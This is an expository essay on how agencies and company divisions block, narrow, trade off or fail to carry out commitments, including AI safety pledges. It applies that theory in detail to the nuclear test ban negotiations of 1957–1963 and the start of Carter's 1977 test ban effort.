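# Internal bureaucratic opposition as a failure point for AI safety agreements

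## How agencies and divisions can defeat a commitment their leader has made

Internal bureaucratic opposition is resistance to a leader's decision from within the leader's own organisation. Political scientists have studied it mostly in foreign and defence policy. Many of their cases come from nuclear arms control, because American presidents who wanted to limit weapons had to work through the departments that built and operated them. Agreements on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have the same weak point. A president may sign a treaty that caps the training of new AI systems, or a chief executive may promise to test every model before release, but other people in the government or company have to carry out these commitments, and some of them may have an interest in not doing so.

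A commitment here means a limit or duty that a leader has publicly accepted, whether by treaty, joint statement, order or company pledge. An agency is a government body with its own mission, budget and staff, such as a defence department, a military staff, an intelligence service or a weapons laboratory. A division is a unit of a company with its own goals and budget, such as product, cloud sales or safety research.

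Formally, no agency or division can overrule the person at the top, who appoints its head and can usually dismiss them. Yet Jimmy Carter wrote in his memoirs that SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, took as much negotiation inside the United States as with the Soviet Union. The arms control scholar Steven Miller (1984) cited this remark in *Politics over Promise* to support his broader claim that domestic politics had stunted arms control as much as any other cause. He acknowledged that the Soviets were hard to negotiate with, the two arsenals did not match, and technology kept changing. But he thought negotiators had overcome these obstacles often enough that they did not fully explain the disappointing record.

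### Three pictures of a government

Whether a government's broken promise looks puzzling depends on how one pictures that government. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political scientist Graham Allison (1968), describes three such pictures and applies each to the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962.

Allison argued that most people use the rational actor model without noticing. They treat a nation as one person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best, and they explain an act by finding the goal that makes it sensible. An analyst who thinks this way and sees a state fail to keep a commitment will conclude that the state never meant to keep it or has changed its mind.

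The organisational process model treats a government as a loose alliance of organisations, each working through rehearsed routines. Leaders can choose only among things that those organisations already know how to do. Allison's rule of thumb was that the best prediction of what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. His example came from Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and reports that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes, but the Navy at Pearl Harbor operated that day exactly as it had the day before. A commitment can fail in the same way if agencies simply continue their routines, even though nobody has decided to break it.

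In the governmental politics model, which scholars call bureaucratic politics, government action results from bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal power. The outcome may be one that none of them wanted.

Allison illustrated his three models with a chess game shown on a screen that displays the moves but not the players. A spectator will at first assume that one player is moving the pieces to win. After several games, he may suspect an alliance of semi-independent organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players who share the pieces and argue over every move. This last possibility would explain why Black loses a knight for no visible gain, if the loss leaves the black rook as chief guardian of the palace.

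All of this concerned governments, but Allison took much of the organisational model from research on business firms by Herbert Simon and by Richard Cyert and James March. That makes it more reasonable to apply the model to an AI company.

### What agencies protect, and why leaders need them

Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon in the 1960s, gave the fullest account of what the bargaining is about. In his view, officials tend to share an idea of their agency's mission, and they judge a proposal by how it would affect that mission, the agency's budget and its freedom to run its own work. His publisher, Brookings, summarizes *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* as arguing that what looks like a concerted attempt to influence another country may be a "shaky compromise" between rivals at home.

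Agencies can defend oddly specific interests. Allison listed eight outcomes that the US Air Force worked to avoid, including any fall in its share of the military budget. John F. Kennedy's first defence budget gave the Air Force about 4 percent more money but a smaller share of the total, and the Air Force protested loudly, which baffled civilians in the defence secretary's office. An agency may therefore fight a change that increases its funding. A limit on weapons is more serious than a smaller budget share because it affects the agency's mission. As Miller pointed out, the Pentagon's job is to provide security by supplying weapons and military options, while arms control seeks security by removing them. Few offices in the Pentagon therefore gain anything from a treaty, and they can obstruct one without acting in bad faith.

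A leader might respond by shutting such people out, but they know things the leader does not. They also draft the options, so much of the answer is already in place by the time a question reaches the top. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (Gelb and Halperin 1972) uses the Bay of Pigs to show how far this influence can go. In early 1961 the CIA needed a new president's approval for a landing in Cuba by exiles whom it had begun to train under Eisenhower. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, and his assistant Richard Bissell stressed the operation's secrecy and so persuaded Kennedy to exclude most of the experts in the State Department and in the CIA itself. They left no papers behind for anyone to analyse. They assured Kennedy that if the landing failed, the exiles could retreat to the nearby mountains and fight as guerrillas. But fewer than a third of the men had any guerrilla training,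 and an almost impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains. The CIA was promoting a project rather than resisting a limit, but a president who wants a limit depends on the same sort of people to say whether it is safe and whether the other side could cheat.

Agencies also speak to legislators. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can stop one. Many senators listen to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the armed services, who advise the president and testify to Congress. Finally, agencies carry out the agreement, and they can be hard to change. Franklin Roosevelt, whom Allison quotes, compared changing anything in the Navy to punching a feather bed until you are exhausted and then finding it just as it was.

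In a University of Chicago dissertation, Tallo describes leaders as choosing between control and competence. Leaders who care more about control exclude the agencies or fill them with loyalists, while those who care more about competence leave the agencies independent and accept the risk of obstruction.

### What follows for an agreement

Miller drew five conclusions about arms control. A government's negotiating position is usually the product of bargaining at home, which makes it slow to form and hard to change once talks are under way. The government has to win over some participants by accommodating their position or making up their loss elsewhere. Those who lose can still take their case to the public and to Congress. Internal critics usually want concessions in return for supporting the treaty in public, as the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs did over SALT I. A president with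 enough will and skill can take control of the process from the agencies, but the other side must still agree and the Senate must still vote.

He also observed that the Joint Chiefs had generally supported the treaties that presidents signed. He took this as a sign of their strength, because they had already got what they needed while the American position was being drafted. An agency's endorsement of a treaty when it is signed is therefore poor evidence that the agency never resisted it.

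Winning support at home for an agreement often means weakening its substance. Miller went further and held that any agreement that survives the whole process will be modest, because a more ambitious one would have failed. That is too strong, since he credits the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 with bringing a large area of weapons technology under strict control.

### Four routes of opposition

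*Blocking* means preventing a commitment from being proposed, signed or ratified. Suppose a president wants to offer a rival power a joint cap on the computing power used to train AI. The head of an intelligence service privately tells the president that he would have to tell the legislature that cheating is undetectable. The president drops the idea without ever raising it with the rival.

*Narrowing* keeps the commitment but reduces what it covers before anyone signs, through thresholds, exemptions or a short duration. In the same invented case, the cap goes ahead, but the defence department's lawyers add an exemption for military systems and set the threshold just above the largest model the department plans to build.

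A *side payment* is a programme, budget or assurance that a leader gives to an opponent inside the government in return for support. For example, a president might win the generals' endorsement of the cap in an AI agreement by promising them a new computing centre for military AI. This expands the military programme that worried the other side, without changing the text of the agreement.

*Non-implementation* occurs when a leader has made a commitment and an agency or division then delays the work, withholds resources, reinterprets the commitment or conceals its noncompliance. Suppose a chief executive pledges that no new model will go on sale until the safety team has tested it for a month. The product division calls its next model an update to the old one, decides that the pledge does not apply, and gives the testers three days.

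From outside, non-implementation can look just like a capacity gap, which is a lack of the staff, skill, money or legal authority to carry out a commitment. A testing office with six engineers and no power to demand access to a model will miss its deadlines even if everyone in it believes in the work. Krasner (1972) argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that large organisations need fixed procedures to function, that new procedures take time to develop, and that the resulting distortions appear even when the people in charge are anxious to do what their leader wants. An opponent who controls the budget can also create a capacity gap by limiting the office to six engineers. The difference between non-implementation and a capacity gap is whether someone who could have supplied the means refused, and why.

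### Two objections to the theory

Krasner mainly wanted, though, to attack the whole approach, which he called misleading, dangerous and compelling. He argued that it misleads because it treats the president as one bargainer among several. The president picks agency heads, decides who gets a hearing, influences budgets, assigns tasks and can dismiss people. Officials also do not reliably speak for their departments. In the 1966 and 1967 debates over Vietnam, the secretary of defence pressed for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives. When agencies do make policy on their own, Krasner argued, it is because the president is not paying attention, and presidents pay attention to what they value.

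He saw a political danger. If the bureaucracy makes the decisions, voters have no one to punish, and leaders may find it convenient to seem ineffectual rather than wicked. Similarly, a chief executive who never meant to keep an AI safety pledge has an incentive to let the public blame the product division.

Even Krasner conceded part of the theory's case on implementation. During the blockade, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its line in from 800 miles to 500 to give the Soviet leader more time, and Allison's evidence suggested that the ships did not move in promptly. Kennedy was giving the crisis nearly all his time, and no leader will supervise an AI agreement that closely for years.

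Later work on presidents and their appointees also partly supports Krasner. Pfiffner (2022), in *President Trump and the Shallow State*, describes resistance from a president's own appointees as highly unusual, because loyalty, shared beliefs and ambition all discourage it. He treats Donald Trump's first term as an exception. Even in this extreme case, Mannes (2024), who used Halperin's catalogue of bureaucratic manoeuvres to study Trump's policy on Syria, traced much of the trouble to the president's inexperience and lack of discipline.

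Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, admired Allison's project but thought his models were not coherent. In their view, the governmental politics model includes so many variables, down to the players' personalities and metabolisms, that it can hardly explain even one case. Allison also tended to conflate conflicts over goals with conflicts over beliefs. Two officials who both want to prevent a war may disagree bitterly about whether a treaty would help, and one would expect them to try persuasion before trading favours.

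Bendor and Hammond also rejected the idea that simple routines must produce predictable behaviour. Under one such routine, each decision is a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the next decision is *kx*(1 − *x*). With *k* at 3.7 and a starting value of 0.4, the next five values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and later values keep fluctuating irregularly. Bendor and Hammond did not suggest that any agency works by this formula. But if a rule this simple can produce erratic results, erratic conduct by an agency is weak evidence of sabotage.

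Their most useful question was why a president would bargain with people he can fire. They found two good reasons. Subordinates may have political support outside the executive branch, above all in Congress, or they may know more than the president does. In the second case, we should not expect open bargaining, because an official who starts to haggle makes the president suspicious. Officials will instead exert influence through what they let the president hear, much as they did before the Bay of Pigs.

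These two sources of power survive the criticism and help show an investigator where to look, as do the limits that Hoyt (2000) put on the theory in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*. He argued that it applies only where a group makes the decision, no single member can settle the matter alone, and opinion is split. By that standard, the Cuban missile crisis was a poor case to build the theory on, because Kennedy chose the blockade himself and his committee only advised him. (Jerel Rosati also examined when the theory holds, in a 1981 test on the SALT talks.) Yet Kennedy settled for a partial nuclear test ban when the Joint Chiefs would not support a complete one. Unlike the blockade, a treaty needed the Senate's approval. A company has no Senate, so a division that wants leverage over its chief executive would have to get it through the board, large investors or important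 customers.

### Judging a case

Anyone who wants to show that internal opposition defeated a commitment has to answer four questions.

1. What did the leader want, on record? A speech is weak evidence. Instructions to negotiators, private notes and money actually spent are better. Memoirs help, with Krasner's warning in mind that leaders gain by blaming the machine. If the leader had serious doubts of their own, the agency may have had little to defeat.

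2. What did the agency want, and why? Its documents may not tell. One of Gelb and Halperin's commandments for officials was to say what will convince, not what you believe, so a memo about undetectable cheating may express a real fear or protect a budget. It helps to see what made the objection go away: better inspections, or more money. Public protest is rare. Time's *The Rules of the Game* quotes Halperin as saying that no full-time official who worked on Vietnam had resigned and publicly given disagreement with the policy as the reason.

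3. What did the agency do? Disliking a commitment is not the same as obstructing it. There has to be an act, such as an exemption written into a draft, a threat to testify or a deadline that someone chose to miss.

4. Does something else explain the outcome better? The usual rivals are the leader's own doubts, the other side's refusal, the legislature and a capacity gap.

Answering the last question often weakens a bureaucratic explanation without ruling it out. In October 1962, ten days passed between the decision to send a spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles. Allison blamed the delay on a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who would control the flights. Krasner checked the dates and found that a plane had set out on the fifth day but turned back with engine failure, and that bad weather then caused further delay. The quarrel could therefore account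 for five days at most.

The opponents may still have been right. Miller, who wanted more arms control, granted that domestic obstacles also protect the United States from bad agreements. An intelligence service that doubts whether anyone could detect a secret training run may be correct, and a leader eager to sign is unlikely to notice. Pfiffner argues that advisers should give the president their honest opinion before a decision and must carry out the decision once it is made, subject to their oath to the Constitution. By that rule, arguing against a draft treaty is part of an official's job, but quietly letting the inspections lapse after ratification is a breach of duty, even if the treaty was a mistake.

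## The nuclear test ban, 1957–1963

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed underground tests. The three governments had opened talks on a ban on all tests five years earlier, and Kennedy still wanted one in the summer of 1963. Miller attributes the narrower treaty to internal opposition, arguing that Kennedy could not persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support a full ban and believed that the Senate would not ratify one without their support. But the American and Soviet governments also never agreed on how many times a year inspectors could visit Soviet territory, and this disagreement may be enough to explain why they settled for a partial ban.

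### Eisenhower's divided advisers

Fallout made testing a political problem. The three countries carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), Burr and Montford's collection of declassified American documents with commentary. The American "Bravo" test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT and almost twice what the testers expected. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

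Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly to protect the country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, also saw the value of a halt. The opposition came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that oversaw the weapons laboratories and built the bombs. He and senior Pentagon officials held that the United States needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower was reluctant to go against the commission, so the question went unresolved for almost four years.

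After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower gave scientists a larger role in the White House, and some of them made the technical case for a ban. In March 1958 a group under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon. The group also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could detect any important programme of secret Soviet tests, except those with small yields. A few days later the Soviet government announced that it had stopped testing.

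Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, led the scientific opposition to a ban. Livermore wanted to develop small "tactical" weapons for the battlefield. It therefore most wanted to carry out small test explosions, which were also the hardest for a foreign monitor to detect. Teller argued that a treaty should leave such tests legal, a position that served his laboratory's interests even if his technical point was sound.

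In August 1958 Teller urged John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission, to lobby Eisenhower. McCone did not want a confrontation and asked Strauss to go instead. Eisenhower told Strauss that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". On 22 August Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. All three rushed to carry out more tests before talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October and the voluntary moratorium took hold. The agencies lost once the president had made up his mind, which is consistent with Krasner's argument.

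### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The agencies had more success with verification, meaning how each side would check that the other was keeping the agreement. An atmospheric test is hard to hide because it throws out radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect far away. A deeply buried test traps most of its debris, so a distant monitor detects only a tremor, which can be hard to tell apart from the frequent tremors that earthquakes produce.

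A seismologist can tell a buried explosion from an earthquake because they begin differently. An explosion pushes the rock outward on every side, so the first movement at every station should be a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is a push at some stations and a pull at others, depending on their direction from the source. One clear initial pull therefore points to an earthquake. So does a source tens of kilometres down, since nobody can bury a bomb that deep.

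But the first movement is often slight, and in a weak tremor background noise hides it, so seismologists can't tell what caused the tremor. Weak tremors are also the most common. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude. A ban that covers small bombs therefore produces many doubtful events, and the only way to settle one is to send people to the site to look for a shaft, fresh digging or radioactivity.

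In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a monitoring network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Their report was unclear about who would staff the posts and how an international body would decide to order an inspection.

Teller then raised doubts about detection, arguing that a country could cheat by muffling its tests. If a bomb goes off in a large cavity instead of packed rock, the hot gas has room to expand, so it presses less violently on the walls and sends a weaker wave into the ground. He suggested that the wave could be reduced to a third or even a tenth of its normal strength. At a tenth, a 20-kiloton bomb would look like a two-kiloton one, well below the level at which the Geneva experts had promised good results. Carson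 Mark of Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, disagreed.

The second doubt came from the Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests. After studying seismic records from Hardtack II, an American test series held just before the moratorium, it concluded that underground tests were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought, and that there were many more earthquakes of the relevant size. Both findings meant that there would be more doubtful events and therefore more inspections would be needed. When the White House scientists made the new data public in January 1959, Soviet negotiators called it a diversion and refused to discuss it. At a White House meeting a few days later, Dulles acknowledged that the change would look to the Soviets like a breach of faith.

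The Soviets were right to challenge the numbers. The Air Force office had overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, by what Burr and Montford call "a significant factor". Burr and Montford describe an ordinary error that lasted because of secrecy, though it looks like sabotage because it helped the Pentagon's case. Even Air Force scientists had begun to question the figures, but the work was so highly classified that several years passed before anyone found the mistake.

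By June 1959 senior officials were discussing 100 inspections a year. McCone thought even that was not quite enough. He said 100 inspections would cover every doubtful event above five kilotons but only about five percent of those below.

### How many inspections were enough?

Christian Herter, standing in for the ailing Dulles, had given a different answer in March. He reported that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". By that standard, inspectors did not have to catch every test, as long as a government considering cheating would fear getting caught.

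The odds of inspecting a secret test show what divided the two men. By the early 1960s, American officials usually called for 20 inspections a year, based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified events in Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors choose 20 of them at random, a single secret test has a one-in-five chance of being inspected. For a series of ten secret tests, the chance that at least one is inspected is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. That chance falls to 52 percent with seven inspections a year and 26 percent with three.

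These odds are too high in that inspectors who visit the right place may still find nothing, but too low in that inspectors would not choose sites at random. The statistician John Tukey was working on ways to select the best sites, and spies or photographs could help. Better seismology would also shorten the list, so that fewer visits gave the same odds. But nobody could calculate how much risk the Soviet government would run, or how many secret tests it would need to gain anything that mattered. In July 1961 a scientific panel under Wolfgang Panofsky judged that the Soviet Union could gain selective superiority within three to four years by testing secretly, but only if it tested extensively, which would make detection more likely.

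In January 1959 McCone proposed banning atmospheric tests and permitting underground ones until the experts had settled verification. Dulles refused because the Soviets could then break off the talks and leave the United States with the blame. Eisenhower offered something close to McCone's plan in April, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, turned it down. The main idea of the 1963 treaty therefore came from the head of an agency that opposed a full ban.

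Khrushchev did compromise elsewhere. He had insisted on a veto over each inspection, but in May 1959 he suggested a fixed yearly quota instead, adding that "no large number would be necessary". By the spring of 1960 negotiators had the outline of a treaty that left small underground tests to a further moratorium, but they had not agreed on the number of inspections or the length of that moratorium. The leaders might have settled both at a summit, but it failed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

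### The end of the moratorium

Kennedy inherited the talks and the pressure to abandon them. Within weeks of his inauguration, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended new tests unless the Geneva negotiators reached agreement within 60 days of reconvening, according to Walter Poole's official history of the Chiefs (2011). They also wanted the number of inspections to rise in proportion to the number of detected events, with no ceiling. Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defence, also pressed for testing. By August 1961 the Chiefs saw a "strong possibility" that the Soviets were already testing in secret, but the CIA found no evidence of it.

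On 30 August the Soviet government announced that it would resume atmospheric tests, and it did so within days. American agencies had tried for nearly three years to end the moratorium, but it was Khrushchev who ended it, under pressure from his own military. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) lists domestic pressure among the obstacles to the test ban talks, alongside technical uncertainty and each side's wish to win over world opinion. But the American pause had survived a change of president even though the Pentagon, the commission and Livermore all disliked it. A halt to testing is unusually easy for a president to enforce on his own government, because nobody has to build or inspect anything and an agency can hardly hide a nuclear explosion from him. When the United States resumed atmospheric testing in 1962, Kennedy reviewed each proposed shot himself and, over the Chiefs'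 protest, vetoed the firing of an Atlas missile with a live warhead.

Verification was never the Chiefs' only objection to a test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. After the first series of these tests, the Chiefs told the Pentagon that a ban would be "most emphatically" against American interests, because no amount of inspection could stop the Soviets from using what they had just learned. In February 1962 the Chiefs said they could not approve even the draft that the United States had presented in April 1961, which exempted small underground tests.

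### Seven or three

In August 1962 American and British negotiators offered the Soviets a choice of two treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections, and the other banned tests only in the three environments where inspections were unnecessary. The Soviets rejected both.

The Cuban missile crisis that October made both leaders more eager for an agreement. In December Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two or three inspections a year and three "black boxes", automatic seismic stations sealed against tampering. He believed he was accepting an American offer. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had discussed numbers privately with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, and afterward the Soviets thought the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that there was no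 interpreter, though Dean's aide confirmed his figures.

| Date | American position on inspections per year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | 100 under discussion inside the government | A small fixed quota |
| April 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 in the draft treaty; 6 as Kennedy's private minimum | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | Full ban still preferred | None |

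The American number fell because research had shown that seismologists could distinguish earthquakes from explosions better than the government had supposed. The Chiefs denied that this justified any significant change. By February 1963, however, they had lost McNamara's support. He now thought that a total ban would preserve the American lead and that Soviet evasions could not critically harm the United States. He and Kennedy also worried more about the spread of nuclear weapons than about Soviet cheating. Kennedy told reporters in March that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s.

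### The Chiefs' memoranda of 1963

In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) sent McNamara a summary of their position. They wrote that they did not oppose a "fully effective" ban in principle, but that the Soviets could develop important new weapons through underground tests too small to detect. They therefore opposed any treaty that did not set a threshold below which the United States could legally test.

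More inspections could not have met the Chiefs' objection, because inspectors visit places where instruments have recorded a tremor, and the Chiefs were worried about tests that left no usable record. The only remedy they offered was to legalise small underground tests, which would have made the ban incomplete. The draft by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which handled such proposals for Kennedy, had no exception for small tests.

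General Maxwell Taylor, whom Kennedy had chosen as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw how the Chiefs' opposition would look to senators. "We have been against many things but have made no affirmative proposals," he complained in June 1963. He asked the Chiefs' staff for a positive position, but they could not produce one. On 22 June the Chiefs concluded in another memorandum, JCSM-463-63, that a comprehensive ban would be incompatible with national security if it forbade tests below the detection threshold and lacked adequate on-site verification.

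Four days later Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, read the Joint Chiefs' statement against a full ban to the Senate Armed Services Committee. McNamara had suggested softer wording, but General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force had refused any change beyond grammar and style. LeMay testified the day after Anderson that the country had to keep testing to stay superior. Kennedy had announced on 10 June that talks on a full ban would soon begin in Moscow, so the Chiefs were publicly opposing a treaty he was about to seek.

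On 2 July Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This removed the dispute over underground tests, but several of the Chiefs disliked a limited ban too. Taylor told Kennedy so on 9 July, in an Oval Office meeting that Kennedy recorded. In the extracts that accompany the John F. Kennedy Library's *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange on Nuclear Test Ban* (2007), Kennedy accepted that the Chiefs would testify and said the hearings "ought to be wide open". He worried that if the Chiefs met and took a formal position against even an atmospheric ban, it would leak while his envoy was in Moscow, and "God we would be in a terrible shape". He preferred that they keep objecting as individuals, and he promised Taylor that they could make their full case to the Senate.

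The Chiefs met anyway. Their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) concedes that a limited ban carried fewer risks than a full one, but calls it "militarily disadvantageous". The United States would lose the chance to study very large weapons of 10 to 100 megatons, the effects of nuclear blasts on its missile silos, and the design of missile defences. The Soviets had probably learned much of this already. They might also get away with small tests high above the remote southern hemisphere, or an occasional large one in outer space. Even if American experts were sure of a violation, they might be unable to prove it to the rest of the world.

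The Chiefs concluded that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could put such a treaty in the national interest. Taylor had wanted the milder word "compensating", but LeMay and General Earle Wheeler of the Army insisted on "overriding". The Chiefs approved the paper but, as Poole records, did not forward it to McNamara.

### Harriman in Moscow

Kennedy had arranged the Moscow talks through private letters with Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Few American officials knew of the decision before he announced it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal account from 1963. At a meeting of officials on 13 June about what the envoy might negotiate, the Defense Department favoured a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which one of its officials saw as a way to move the government away from the full test ban.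 A diplomat, Llewellyn Thompson, raised the partial ban.

The envoy was Averell Harriman, an under secretary of state. His instructions of 10 July were to seek the most comprehensive ban he could get and, if necessary, settle for one limited to the three environments. On 15 July Khrushchev told him and Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, that he would allow no inspections and was withdrawing the two or three he had offered. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks quotes Harriman's telegram, which said there was "obviously no use arguing point". Harriman and Hailsham put on record that their governments preferred a full ban, then turned to the limited one.

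The remaining negotiations took ten days. Harriman gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions. In exchange, the Soviets accepted a right to withdraw from the treaty, and the negotiators settled on three months' notice. The Joint Chiefs had pressed strongly for a quick exit, so they had shaped the text before they endorsed it. The Soviets also dropped their demand for a non-aggression pact. Harriman guessed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly to isolate China, which was building its own bomb and would refuse to sign.

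In Washington, McNamara suggested a new study of whether the ban served American interests. McCone, by then director of the CIA, talked him out of it at a meeting on 21 July. McCone wrote in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) that the administration had passed the point of decision, and that if news of the study leaked, the administration would appear to be only now asking whether its own treaty was wise. He expected the Chiefs, Teller and some laboratory directors to protest. He told Strauss that he could not oppose an atmospheric ban because he had favoured one since 1959.

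### The price of the Chiefs' support

Kennedy met the Chiefs on 24 July and asked them to weigh "the broadest considerations, not just military factors". They questioned senior scientists and officials, whose answers were mostly reassuring. On 12 August they approved a paper by Taylor, the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, which supported ratification if the government adopted four safeguards:

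1. *Underground tests.* The United States would run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground testing to improve its weapons in every area of military importance.
2. *Laboratories.* It would maintain modern weapons laboratories and research programmes that could attract and keep good scientists.
3. *Readiness.* It would keep the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required them or the Soviets broke the treaty.
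4. *Detection.* It would improve its ability to monitor the treaty, detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The first two safeguards were fairly pure side payments, providing money and work for the laboratories and the weapons programme. The third was insurance, and the fourth would make the treaty work better. The Chiefs had already included steady underground testing and readiness to resume atmospheric tests among the criteria in their July memorandum.

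Poole calls the August paper an about-face with few equals in the Chiefs' history. The Chiefs certainly reversed their position on cheating. In July they had listed the gains that the Soviets could make through secret tests, and four weeks later they called such gains "a relatively minor factor". But their position on the main question, whether the treaty was justified, changed less than Poole suggests. They had said in July that only non-military benefits could justify the treaty, and in August they concluded that it might bring such benefits by slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and widening the split between the Soviet Union and China. LeMay told senators that he still saw a net military disadvantage and had approved the treaty for political reasons. He and his colleagues denied that anyone had forced them to approve it.

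The Soviets may have felt cheated by the safeguards. Thompson had apparently told their ambassador, or at least considered telling him, that the United States would hold back on underground tests unless the Soviets overdid theirs. The August memorandum on the origins of Harriman's mission mentions two conflicting records of this and remarks that the Soviets "must view the safeguards problem as a low blow".

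Kennedy assured congressional leaders that he would carry out the safeguards, and on 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It needed 66 of the 99 votes cast, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had changed sides. The Chiefs had testified in favour of the treaty before the vote.

The promised underground programme went ahead. The United States had carried out roughly 330 nuclear tests when it signed the treaty, and it carried out more than 700 afterwards, all underground, before it stopped in 1992. The treaty benefited public health by ending American atmospheric tests and the fallout from them, but it did little to slow the development of new weapons.

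### Did the Chiefs cost Kennedy the full ban?

Miller has good evidence that the Chiefs could have stopped a full ban. They had testified against one in June, and their April memorandum left almost no room for a version they could accept. Burr and Montford also judge that the Chiefs' opposition in the Senate would have doomed the administration's plans.

Harriman was still under instructions to seek a full ban when he arrived in Moscow, and he gave it up because Khrushchev refused every inspection. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Better relations between Kennedy and his generals would not have changed Khrushchev's mind.

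Miller's argument works better for the preceding winter, when the Soviets were offering two or three inspections and Kennedy would not go below six. The Chiefs resisted each concession, and Kennedy knew that any treaty had to get through the Senate. He might have accepted three inspections if he had not had to defend that number to senators. But Miller offers no evidence of this, and advisers who wanted a ban also thought inspections were necessary. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told him that black boxes could not replace inspections because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes. The Soviets also did not respond when Kennedy reduced the number of inspections he was asking for from ten to seven.

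Soviet refusal therefore better explains why the full ban failed in July 1963 than the Joint Chiefs' opposition does. The Chiefs would probably have defeated the ban in the Senate if Khrushchev had agreed to it, but their opposition to a full ban that Moscow was willing to negotiate was not properly tested until Carter sought one in 1977.

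## Carter's comprehensive test ban, 1977–1980

Jimmy Carter came closer to a full test ban than Kennedy had. Alan Neidle, a senior member of the American delegation, estimated that American, Soviet and British negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 percent of a treaty text by the end of 1977, Carter's first year in office. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had conceded the main point in dispute, and his negotiators were willing to discuss inspections, which Khrushchev had refused outright in July 1963. Carter wanted a ban with no end date, but during 1978 he cut the proposed length to five years and then to three, and he never signed a test ban treaty.

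### From a permanent ban to a three-year one

The main dispute of 1977 was over "peaceful nuclear explosions", which the Soviet government promoted for digging canals and recovering oil. American officials feared that these explosions could hide weapons tests. On 2 November Brezhnev agreed to suspend them and proposed a three-year treaty. In January 1978 the Americans accepted voluntary inspections, under which either side could ask to visit a suspicious site and the other could refuse. This was a smaller concession than it seems. *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012), a Columbia University thesis based on declassified papers, cites the physicist Steve Fetter's point that a government hiding a test would turn inspectors away even if the treaty made inspections mandatory.

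Carter had more trouble with his own government. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, and Paul Warnke, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Energy Department, which now oversaw the weapons laboratories, opposed it. In March 1978 Donald Kerr, the Energy Department official in charge of weapons programmes, testified against the ban before a House committee. He said it would undermine confidence in existing warheads and stop work on new ones. He also doubted it would prevent proliferation, because a country can build a simple bomb without testing it.

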